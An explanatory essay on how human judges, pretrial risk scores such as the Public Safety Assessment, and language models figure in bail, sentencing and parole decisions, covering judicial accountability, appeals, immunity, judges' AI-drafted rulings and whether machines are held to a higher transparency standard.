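# Human Judges, AI Systems and Decisions About Liberty: Accountability, Appeal and Delegation

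## What would it mean for a machine to decide whether someone is locked up?

A liberty decision is an official decision on whether the state detains or releases a person. The main ones are bail, sentencing, parole and immigration detention. Human officials make these decisions, but over the past few decades many have come to work with computed risk estimates, and language models can now read a case file and draft a ruling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of the field, that the research on risk tools is overwhelmingly American.

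Bail is the earliest and fastest of these decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person on a promise to return (release on own recognizance, which Wisconsin calls a signature bond), require a deposit of money (cash bail), attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or in some cases order detention. According to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), over 10 million people a year are booked into American jails, and they usually appear in court within 24 to 36 hours. The hearing may take only minutes. In the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Triage Score*, there was no hearing at this stage. The judge logged into an online system, read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account, which was a paragraph or two long, and ruled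 without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The law still presumes defendants innocent at this stage, but those who cannot raise the cash may stay in jail until their case ends.

Sentencing follows a conviction. A judge hears both sides, often with a report from a probation officer, in a hearing that can last from a few minutes for a petty offence to days for a grave one. The sentence can range from no custody to life in prison. Parole boards decide later, mostly out of public view, whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends. They read the prisoner's file and often interview the prisoner. Immigration detention, unlike these, requires no criminal charge, and it can last days or years. In the United States, an immigration officer usually makes the initial decision. In some cases it can be reviewed by an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department rather than an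 independent court.

### The steps of delegation

Delegation means that the official who holds the power to make a decision hands part or all of it to another person or to a system. The clearest examples are in pretrial release, where dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores the risks of releasing someone before trial.

| What the system does | What the official does | Present-day example |
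|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Weighs it and decides | The criminal history printed with a PSA report |
| Gives a score | Decides what the score is worth | The PSA's risk scores; COMPAS, a commercial rival |
| Recommends an outcome | Accepts, changes or ignores it | The Decision-Making Framework, a formula that turns PSA scores into advice on bail |
| Sets a default | Has to act in order to depart from it | The Release Conditions Matrix, a grid of presumed conditions for each pair of PSA scores |
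| Decides | Nothing, unless someone appeals | None among the criminal-justice tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed |

One tool can fit several rows of the table. Judges in Utah, for example, received a single printout with the criminal history, the scores and the recommendation. The default in the table is weak because it concerns only the conditions of release. A judge consults the matrix after deciding to release the person.

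A "human in the loop" rule requires a human to review the system's output and make the final decision. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. In autonomous judging, a machine's ruling takes effect without a human having decided the case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used records from a Wisconsin trial to estimate how the PSA or a language model would have performed if it had made the bail decisions instead of the judge.

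### The Public Safety Assessment, step by step

The PSA is a risk assessment instrument, a formula that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed it in 2013 from about 750,000 past cases. It covers three events that could happen before trial: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

To score someone with the Public Safety Assessment, court or jail staff first look up nine facts: the person's age at arrest; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; any past misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed dates; and any past sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not among them. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national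 initiative that supports courts using the tool, prohibits staff from counting juvenile history or anything the person tells them in an interview. It also prohibits them from scoring anyone while the state or national criminal history database is down.

Software then adds up the points. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) bars staff from doing the sum by hand because people make mistakes. Each fact carries a different weight for each of the three events. The software converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests into separate scores from 1 to 6. For violent arrest, it gives only a yes or no, adding a "violence flag" if the total is four points or more.

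Take an invented defendant, Daniel, whom the police arrest for theft at the age of 22. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served no time. Another charge is still pending against him, and eight months ago he missed a court date. The points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him this result:

| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
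|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | not used | 0 | not used |
| No violent conviction | not used | 0 | 0 |
| One missed date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No older missed date | 0 | not used | not used |
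| No past sentence to incarceration | not used | 0 | not used |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | score 4 | score 5 | no flag |

The Decision-Making Framework, a fixed formula that each locality writes for itself, turns Daniel's scores into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during its trial of the PSA. That version automatically recommended cash bail for anyone who had a violence flag, had been extradited, or faced one of several serious violent charges. For everybody else, it recommended a signature bond if both six-point scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise. Daniel has a 5 for new arrest, so the recommendation is cash bail.

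If Daniel had been 23, he would have lost two points and scored 4 and 4, and the recommendation would have been to release him on his signature. The manual uses age at arrest, not at the time of the alleged offence, so if he was about to turn 23, arresting him a few weeks later would have changed the advice to the judge even though the rest of his history was the same.

The points are statistical and appear to come from a standard regression on past cases, with the results rounded to whole numbers. They are the same in every jurisdiction. The rule that turns a 5 into cash bail is a policy choice that can't be derived from a regression. Dane County could have set the threshold at 6, in which case Daniel would have been released on a signature. Local officials, including judges, prosecutors and public defenders, set these thresholds together. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*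 (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, reports that the officials' choices usually reflect local goals, statutes and the money available for supervision.

The score itself reflects some policy choices, so score and policy are not fully separate. Each jurisdiction draws up its own list of violent offences, which affects both the flag and the points for past violent convictions. The developers also chose to predict arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as what the defendant does.

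A county can change how its courts use the scores without changing the statistics behind them. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* calls the Decision-Making Framework outdated and urges courts to replace it with the Release Conditions Matrix, which contains no recommendation of detention or money bail. A 2021 presentation by the same organization, *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix*, gave Dane County the same advice. In Multnomah County, Oregon, as Lovins and Magnuson describe, judges do not use the scores to decide between release and detention. Daniel's scores of 4 and 5 would only be used there to suggest how often he should report to a monitoring officer if the judge released him on conditions. The county also leaves the violence flag out of the report to judges because it doubts that the flag is reliable.

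### Scores and rulings

Daniel's score describes a group, so a court cannot tell from it whether he himself would be arrested again before trial. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) followed felony defendants in two New Mexico judicial districts. Among those with Daniel's score of 5 for new arrest, 66.0% were not arrested again before trial, compared with 71.9% of those who scored 4. If Dane County's defendants behaved like New Mexico's, about two in three people with a 5, which is on the wrong side of the county's line, would be expected to avoid a new arrest, a share not very different from that of people just across the line.

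American law allows detention before trial only where no conditions of release could give reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime, so whoever rules on detention has to judge what conditions would achieve. A risk score does not measure that. As Imai and colleagues point out, it estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, not whether intervening would help. They separate defendants into four groups: those who would avoid a new arrest either way, those whom cash bail would keep from a new arrest, those who would be rearrested whatever the court did, and those who would be rearrested only if the court imposed bail. The same formula could rate defendants from any of the last three groups as "high risk" or not, though bail would prevent a new arrest in only one of those groups.

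The formula also leaves out much by design. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge. That person's PSA scores will be very low, but few judges would decide on the scores alone. The judge can hear from the lawyers and the victim, and can ask about a job or a family. At sentencing the judge may also weigh deterrence and what the defendant deserves, neither of which is a prediction about the defendant. Unlike a judge's ruling, a score of 5 has no legal force until an official with the power to detain makes an order. In Dane County, the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Randomised trials have since measured how often judges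 do each.

### COMPAS and language models

Anyone with Daniel's record and the published tables can check his PSA scores. Outsiders cannot do the same with COMPAS, a widely debated instrument that courts have used in sentencing and other decisions, because its owner, the private company Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged that secrecy in the state's highest court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that outsiders who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a simple weighted sum. If that is right, the opacity of COMPAS, meaning the degree to which outsiders cannot see or understand the real causes of its output, is due more to commercial secrecy than to complexity. Most risk instruments in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas of this kind. The only real-world exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi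 found was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that uses a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees.

Large language models are AI systems trained on text. Unlike the PSA, they have no fixed list of nine facts or table of points, and no one can recompute their answers by hand. A model can take in the lawyers' arguments, the statute and the officer's account of the arrest, of which the PSA uses only the charge, and it can write a ruling with reasons in the form a judge would use. The same model could work at any step of delegation, from summarising a file to deciding the case. Its reasons are easy to read, unlike a risk score's, but they are also text the model has generated, and may not describe what led to the outcome.

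Judges can't be inspected in that way either. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, a judge's prediction depends on the recorded facts, on unrecorded ones such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and on noise, including the judge's own tiredness. Lovins and Magnuson write that judges weigh the usual factors so differently that people with similar records and charges get different treatment in the same court system. Some judges will be wrong about Daniel, and none could fully show how they reached their view of him. The law still lets them decide, and many people who accept that would refuse to let a machine do so, even one that made fewer mistakes. The question is whether something about human judges justifies that difference, or whether people are just used to being judged by other people.

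## How are human judges held to account?

Accountability is one possible justification for leaving decisions about liberty to human judges. Unlike a machine, a judge may have to answer to voters, a disciplinary body or a higher court. The strength of this justification depends on how often any of them changes a ruling or penalizes a judge.

### Choosing and removing judges

The president nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they hold office for life. Congress can remove them only by impeachment, which takes a majority in the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate removed eight judges between 1789 and 2024, most of them for corruption, perjury or tax evasion. By custom, Congress has not removed judges for their rulings since the Senate acquitted Justice Samuel Chase in 1805. Magistrate judges, who usually decide bail in federal cases, have less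 protection, since district judges appoint them for eight-year terms.

State courts handle most American criminal cases, and most states hold some kind of election for their trial judges. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, counted 22 states with nonpartisan elections and 9 with partisan ones. Sitting judges in 13 states face a retention election, a yes-or-no vote with no opponent, and 11 states appoint judges without any election. The counts total more than 50 because a few states use more than one system.

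Judges rarely lose these elections, and many never face an opponent. In Washington State, judges filed for re-election 456 times between 1995 and 2006. They faced a challenger 39 times in the primary and only four times in the general election (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012, *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*).

Voters in some states can also recall a judge before the term ends. In 2018 Californians recalled Aaron Persky because they thought the six-month jail sentence he had given a Stanford student for sexual assault was too short. The sentence was lawful, and the state's judicial commission had already looked into the case and found no misconduct.

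### Sentences near elections

Political accountability means control of officials by voters or elected bodies. It can conflict with judicial independence, the protection of judges from pressure over the outcome of particular cases. Supporters of judicial elections argue that elections keep sentencing close to what the public wants. Opponents reply that only the facts and the law should settle a case, so the date of an election should not affect anyone's sentence.

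Facing re-election affected how judges sentenced in Pennsylvania, according to Huber and Gordon (2004) in *Accountability and Coercion*. They reasoned that voters know little about judges and mostly hear about sentences that look too light, because police officers and victims' groups publicise those. Complaints about heavy sentences get little notice because nearly every convict makes them. Huber and Gordon therefore expected judges who want to stay in office to become harsher as the vote approaches, whatever their own views.

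Huber and Gordon tested whether judges give longer sentences as a retention vote approaches, using 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s. Pennsylvania's judges face a retention vote every ten years, but not all in the same year, so they could compare judges at different points in their terms. They controlled for the recommended sentence, the crime, the defendant and the year, and in one version for the identity of the judge. Sentences were longer just before a vote than at the start of a term, by 24 to 37% of the median sentence of about a year. Across all the cases, they attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of extra prison time to the elections.

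Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania sentencing data, but found that judges with a record of severe sentences became milder before elections, while those with a record of light sentences became harsher. If they are right, elections make some judges more lenient, contrary to Huber and Gordon's theory, which predicts that none will.

Berdejó and Yuchtman studied Washington State, where judges serve four-year terms. They examined 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault, and found that those given at the end of a judge's term were about 10% (6.8 months) longer than those given at the beginning. They also tested several explanations other than re-election pressure. Judges about to retire showed no such rise, although they had in earlier terms, when they had to run again. Sentences for less visible crimes did not follow Washington's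 electoral cycle, and neither did sentences in neighbouring Oregon, which elects its judges on a different schedule. Among judges who drew no challenger, sentences became less severe at the end of July, when the deadline for opponents to enter the race had passed. The campaigns for governor and attorney general can't explain that drop, because election day was still more than three months away.

Most of the increase in Washington came from judges sentencing above the range in the state's guidelines, which they did about 50% more often at the end of the cycle. When Berdejó and Yuchtman counted those sentences as if they were at the top of the range, the effect almost disappeared. The law had given judges this discretion to deal with unusual crimes.

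The effect varies by state. Dippel and Poyker ran the same analysis in ten states and found clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. They ruled out cycles in Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky, and the results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. Virginia, which appoints its judges, had no significant cycle. Cycles were stronger where judges more often faced challengers and where their campaigns had more donors.

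So voters do have some control, even over judges who will almost certainly keep their seats. Berdejó and Yuchtman do not claim to know whether the longer or the shorter sentences were better for the public. But people who committed the same crime received different sentences depending on how close the judge's election was, which is hard to defend on any theory of punishment. Newspapers also give voters an unrepresentative sample of judges' sentencing. Berdejó and Yuchtman found 4,603 newspaper stories about sentencing by Washington's trial judges. About 80% of the stories involved a violent crime of the kind they studied, but those crimes made up less than 7% of the sentences in their data.

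### Complaints about conduct

Disciplinary bodies deal with a judge's behaviour and leave the correctness of rulings to the appeal courts. In the federal system, anyone can file a complaint with the chief judge of the circuit, the regional group of courts where the judge sits. The chief judge can dismiss it or appoint a special committee of judges to investigate. A council of judges can then censure the judge, stop assigning them cases or ask them to retire, but it cannot remove a judge with life tenure. At most, the process can lead to impeachment.

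Disciplinary complaints against U.S. federal judges seldom get past a chief judge's review. U.S. Courts' *Table S-22 Judicial Complaints* (2025) records 1,857 new complaints in the year to September 2025. By far the most common allegation, made 1,603 times, concerned the merits of a ruling, which a disciplinary complaint cannot challenge. Chief judges sent three complaints to special committees, and the judicial councils did not censure or suspend anyone. Donahue (2026), in *How Common Is It for Special Committee Members to Not Be Identified?*, calls it highly rare for a complaint to reach a committee.

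Most complainants are people with a case before the judge, so a high dismissal rate is unsurprising. Law clerks, who work closely with judges, rarely complain. Above the Law's *Just 2 Federal Law Clerks Filed Complaints Against Judges Last Year* (2026) reports that in the judiciary's 2023 survey, 106 clerks described mistreatment serious enough for a complaint, but clerks filed only three complaints that year. Clerks have no legal protection against retaliation.

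Complaints to state commissions lead to more consequences. *Judicial complaints hit record in NY* (2026) reports that New York's commission received 3,363 complaints in 2025 and that its investigations led to 28 resignations and seven public censures. One of the judges who resigned had failed to step aside from cases involving lawyers who worked on his re-election campaign. In California, the most common ground for discipline was rudeness and other poor conduct in court, with 20 acts, while bias or the appearance of bias accounted for 18 and failure to ensure someone's rights for seven, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Types of Conduct Resulting in Discipline in 2025* (2026). None of these bodies is likely to discipline a judge who is courteous, impartial and punctual, even if many of the judge's bail decisions are wrong.

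### Reasons and appeals

The remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal, in which a higher court re-examines the ruling and can change it. Federal district courts try cases, 13 courts of appeals review their rulings, and the Supreme Court takes a small number of cases from there. States have similar hierarchies. The appeal judges, usually three, work from the written record and do not hear the witnesses again.

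Open hearings and written reasons are important because they produce the record. Federal judges must give written reasons when they detain someone before trial, and must state their reasons for a sentence in open court. A reporter or a relative can usually attend the hearing, though Utah's online bail rulings were made without one.

The standard of review determines how closely the higher court looks. Suppose Daniel, the invented defendant from the previous section, appeals against his bail. The usual standards would apply like this:

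| Kind of question | Example from Daniel's case | Standard | What the appeal judges ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Does the statute allow cash bail for this charge? | Fresh decision (*de novo*) | What is the right answer? |
| Fact | Did he miss a court date eight months ago? | Clear error | Are we firmly convinced that the judge was wrong? |
| Judgment | Is the amount of bail suitable? | Abuse of discretion | Could a reasonable judge have done this? |

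Courts differ over which standard suits a detention order as a whole, since it mixes all three kinds of question. In general, appeal courts review questions of law most strictly and defer most to the judge on the matters that usually decide bail and sentencing. In Pennsylvania at the time of Huber and Gordon's study, a defendant whose sentence fell within the guideline range could challenge it only for a clerical mistake or because applying the guidelines was "clearly unreasonable". A judge could therefore add several months to a sentence before an election with little risk that a higher court would object.

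Reversals are uncommon. In the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts, federal appeals courts reversed 7.9% of the rulings they reviewed on the merits and 7.5% of those in criminal cases. The D.C. Circuit, which reversed 153 of 176 criminal rulings, inflates the criminal figure, which is 5.4% without it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Type and Disposition of Appeals Cases* records 2,815 appeals by defendants against their original sentences in fiscal 2025. Defendants won a reversal in 228 of them, or 8.1%, and all 228 went back to the trial court.

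These rates do not measure how often judges are wrong, because deference leaves some mistakes uncorrected and the rates also depend on who appeals. Defendants bring many weak appeals because they have little to lose. The government appealed against only 14 original sentences and won reversals in 11. The Supreme Court, which picks its own cases, reversed 74.6% of them in the term that began in October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*.

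### When the appeal comes too late

The median federal appeal took 10.2 months from notice of appeal to decision, according to U.S. Courts figures for the same year. State courts were similar in the National Center for State Courts' last close study, *Achieving Timely Resolution for Criminal Appeals in State Courts* (2016), which found that half of criminal appeals took 297 days or less.

Most jail stays are much shorter. Zeng (2025), in *Jails Report Series 2024 Preliminary Data Release*, reports that local jails held 657,500 people in mid-2024 and had 7.9 million admissions over a year, fewer than the 10 million bookings that Lovins and Magnuson give. Zeng's figures imply an average stay of about a month, including people serving short sentences. Stays are longer in some big cities. Vital City's *How Long People Stay is the Problem* puts the New York City average at 114 days in 2022, still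 far less than ten months.

Courts hear bail appeals faster than ordinary ones, and federal law requires them to rule promptly. But the defendant needs a lawyer who will file quickly, and a detention of a few days may end before anyone has read the appeal. Once the defendant is released or the case has ended, the higher court usually has nothing left to decide. It then dismisses the appeal, and the judge never finds out whether the detention was lawful.

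Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial research in 2025 covers broad array of system practices* reports that judges in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, granted 60% of prosecutors' requests to detain people before trial. Prosecutors later dropped the charges in 37% of the cases where judges ordered detention, after the accused had spent a median of 120 days in jail. An appeal could not restore that time, though a dropped charge does not prove that the judge was wrong to detain someone.

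Habeas corpus, another route to a court, is an order that makes whoever is holding a person justify the detention in law. People in immigration detention use it to reach an independent federal judge. Convicted prisoners mostly use it after their ordinary appeals have failed, and if they lose in a federal district court, they generally need permission to appeal. In the year to September 2025, the courts of appeals disposed of 4,681 prisoner petitions on the merits, a category that also includes suits over prison conditions. Almost half ended at the permission stage, and the courts reversed about 4%.

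### Suing the judge

Someone who spends a month in jail because of a judge's mistake will almost never get damages from the judge. Judicial immunity bars such suits, even over a malicious ruling. Its defenders argue that every case has a loser, and a judge whom any loser could sue might rule to avoid lawsuits. The loser is supposed to appeal instead.

The leading case, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), shows how broad judicial immunity is. In 1971 Harold Stump, a judge in Indiana, approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, whose doctors told her they were removing her appendix. She learned the truth after she married, and sued. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that Stump was immune, because he had the power to hear such petitions and approving a petition is something judges normally do. She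 had been unable to appeal against his decision because she did not know about it.

The two exceptions to immunity are non-judicial acts and acts done in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Immunity does not protect judges from prosecution. Mark Ciavarella, a Pennsylvania judge, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2011. He had taken an illegal payment from the builder of a juvenile detention centre and sent children there.

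T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, tried to use both exceptions against a judge he accused of letting AI decide his motions. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Mari Parlade, a family court judge in Nevada, had denied five of his motions together because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had read the motions and that Parlade had not checked. In his federal lawsuit, he argued that a judge who relies "wholly" on AI has handed over the whole decision, and so has not performed a judicial act.

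Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on August 12, 2026. She applied a four-factor test for whether an act is judicial:

1. Is it a normal judicial function?
2. Did the events occur in the judge's chambers?
3. Did the controversy centre on a case pending before the judge?
4. Did the events arise from a confrontation with the judge in his or her official capacity?

She wrote that issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function, that the dispute was about Phillips's pending case, and that he had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers. He had also cited no authority for the claim that Parlade lacked jurisdiction.

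The court did not find that Parlade had used AI or that a judge may let AI decide a case. Berman points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Phillips had also brought at least ten federal suits over his state court proceedings, none successful, by a magistrate judge's count in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

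The reasoning would still apply to a judge who really had delegated everything, because the test depends on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how the judge reached the result. The litigant could appeal, but could not collect damages from the judge. Whether the litigant could sue the software's maker is a separate question.

### Judges who used AI

Two federal judges have had to explain rulings that AI helped to write. On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. Three days later, Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In both cases, lawyers for the defendants found the errors.

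Wingate at first replaced his order with a backdated version, removed the original from the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. On October 6, Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to both judges, asked whether they or their staff had used AI, and told them to put the original orders back on the docket.

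Both judges then admitted that their staff had used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes their letters. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with an early draft that should never have gone out. Wingate now requires a second review of every draft and printed copies of every case it cites. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Neals introduced a written ban on using AI to draft opinions and added further layers of review.

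The judiciary had already issued interim guidance to its judges and staff that July. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) wrote that the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and reminds judges that they are accountable for all work done with AI's help. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the guidance does not ban AI and that the courts declined to release it to the press.

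In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals commented on judges' use of AI in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a dispute over Texas election law. The trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an aid in an election case, though it was unclear whether it was this one. Jones quoted Grassley's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgment to AI tools. Her comments, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking*, are a warning and set no rule about what judges may do.

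Grassley's inquiry ended in apologies and new office procedures. The faulty orders were discovered because they were written down and the other side had lawyers with a reason to check them. A bail ruling made in a few minutes, with a line or two of explanation, leaves little to check.

Judges are accountable mainly as officials in a hierarchy of courts. A higher court can replace a judge's order, but the judge seldom pays damages or loses the job. Elections are the main exception, and in several states they have made sentences longer. Someone in jail needs another court to review the order in time, and a court can do that whether or not the judge can be punished. A court might be able to review a machine's ruling in the same way.

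## Is it a double standard to demand more openness from machines than from judges?

An appeal court reviews a ruling largely by examining the reasons for it, and a common objection to machine rulings is that nobody can see why the machine reached them. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that human decision-makers could not pass that test either, and that applying it only to machines is a double standard.

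### The double-standard argument

Their argument has five steps:

1. People cannot see most of the mental processes behind their own decisions, and nor can anyone else.
2. The reasons they give often come to them afterwards, and may differ from what caused the decision.
3. Courts and the public accept such reasons anyway, even for bail and parole.
4. A machine can give reasons of the same kind, so it can be at least as transparent as a person.
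5. Demanding more transparency from the machine, for a decision with the same stakes, is therefore unjustified.

To explain why ordinary reasons should be good enough, Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires and ignoring the mechanism underneath. If Mary stays in on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends do not need to know what her neurons were doing to understand why. A judge's reasons for a sentence are longer, but Zerilli and colleagues think they are of the same kind.

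To show that a machine can do as well, they point to software that queries a system from outside and reports which factors counted most, or what change would have produced a different result. Daniel, for example, could learn that being a year older would have led the system to recommend release, and few judges could give him such an exact explanation.

Zerilli and colleagues want regular performance checks on sensitive decisions such as parole, whether a person or a machine makes them, so their argument does not imply that any reason for a decision is good enough. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

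### Are judges' reasons the real ones?

Most of the evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* comes from general psychology. People give recent events too much weight, see correlations that do not exist, and cannot keep track of more than three or four relationships at once. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review which found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although most of them try hard to be impartial. These findings make it likely that judges are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, but they do not show how often.

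Experiments on judges give more direct evidence. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling under appeal differed by 45% between the two defendants. With so few judges, the size of that gap is uncertain. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but did not mention the defendant's characteristics, so readers could not have told from those reasons that the characteristics mattered.

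Something similar may happen in bail decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an algorithm to predict from a mug shot alone whether a judge would jail the defendant. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the least favourable mug shots 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the most favourable ones. The gap between people arrested for violent and for nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Controlling for age, gender, race and attractiveness made little difference to the mug-shot gap.

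Part of the pattern was that judges more often released people who looked well groomed or had heavier faces. Even staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known this. These are correlations, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have proved that the faces caused the rulings. If the faces did affect the rulings, judges were reacting to something that probably appeared in none of their stated reasons.

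### Why people think they understand judges

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that people worry less about opaque humans than about opaque machines partly because they overestimate how well they understand other humans. In one experiment, 400 online participants read about parole decisions. Half read that a judge on a parole board estimates the risk of reoffending, and half read that COMPAS does. Some participants immediately rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), while others first tried to explain it in detail. Bonezzi and colleagues repeated the test twice, each time with about 400 new participants, asking once about recruiters who assess video interviews and once about radiologists who read scans.

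| Decision | Decider | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Hiring | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had tried to explain the judge's process rated their understanding of it about 2.1 points lower than people who had not. For the algorithm, the difference was 0.9 points, so among people who had tried to explain the process, ratings for the judge were only slightly higher than ratings for the algorithm.

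Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another human makes it the same way. To test this, they told some of a new group of 400 participants that ordinary people find reoffending easy to predict, and told the rest that it is very hard. Participants then rated their understanding before and after trying to explain how the decision was made. In the easy group, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the hard group, they fell by 0.48 and 0.91, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. People with less confidence in their own judgment claimed less understanding of the judge from the start, while their ratings of the algorithm hardly changed. Asking participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist had a similar effect.

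None of these participants knew anything about a particular judge or formula. A defence lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for ten years may understand her quite well, and a participant with the PSA's points table could have explained that formula completely. The experiments help explain why the public tolerates unexplained rulings from judges, but they do not establish that judges and machines are equally hard to understand.

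### Faults that reasons do not reveal

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe malfunctions as one kind of situation that calls for more openness from machines. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, a faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle and the stabilising software pushed the nose down. The crash killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing, but that explanation would not help an engineer prevent another crash. The engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Human brains have faults too, but nobody can inspect or redesign a judge's brain in the same way. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people are more responsible for machines because they can design them as they like, and so should by default demand more openness from machines.

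If a county's bail software added up the points wrongly, a list of the most important factors would not reveal the mistake. Daniel's lawyer would need the points table, and perhaps the code.

The other situation Günther and Kasirzadeh describe is the "proper" black box, a system whose internal features match no human concept. An image classifier might recognise dogs by an arithmetic combination of pixel colours that means nothing to anyone. Any plain-language reason for its output can only be an approximation, and nobody can check how close it is. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the only explanation left is a technical account of the design. But Daniel could do little with such an account, which in a detention case is a better reason to avoid the system than to publish its workings.

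### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Even if machines are as transparent as people, the same amount of transparency may not be enough for both. Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human minds are opaque in stable ways that are similar from person to person, because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems differ in their data and goals, and they change quickly. People know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect from a judge. A racist judge will be racist in predictable ways, whereas a machine could discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. Hill would apply the same rule to humans, so if there were new kinds of people who varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

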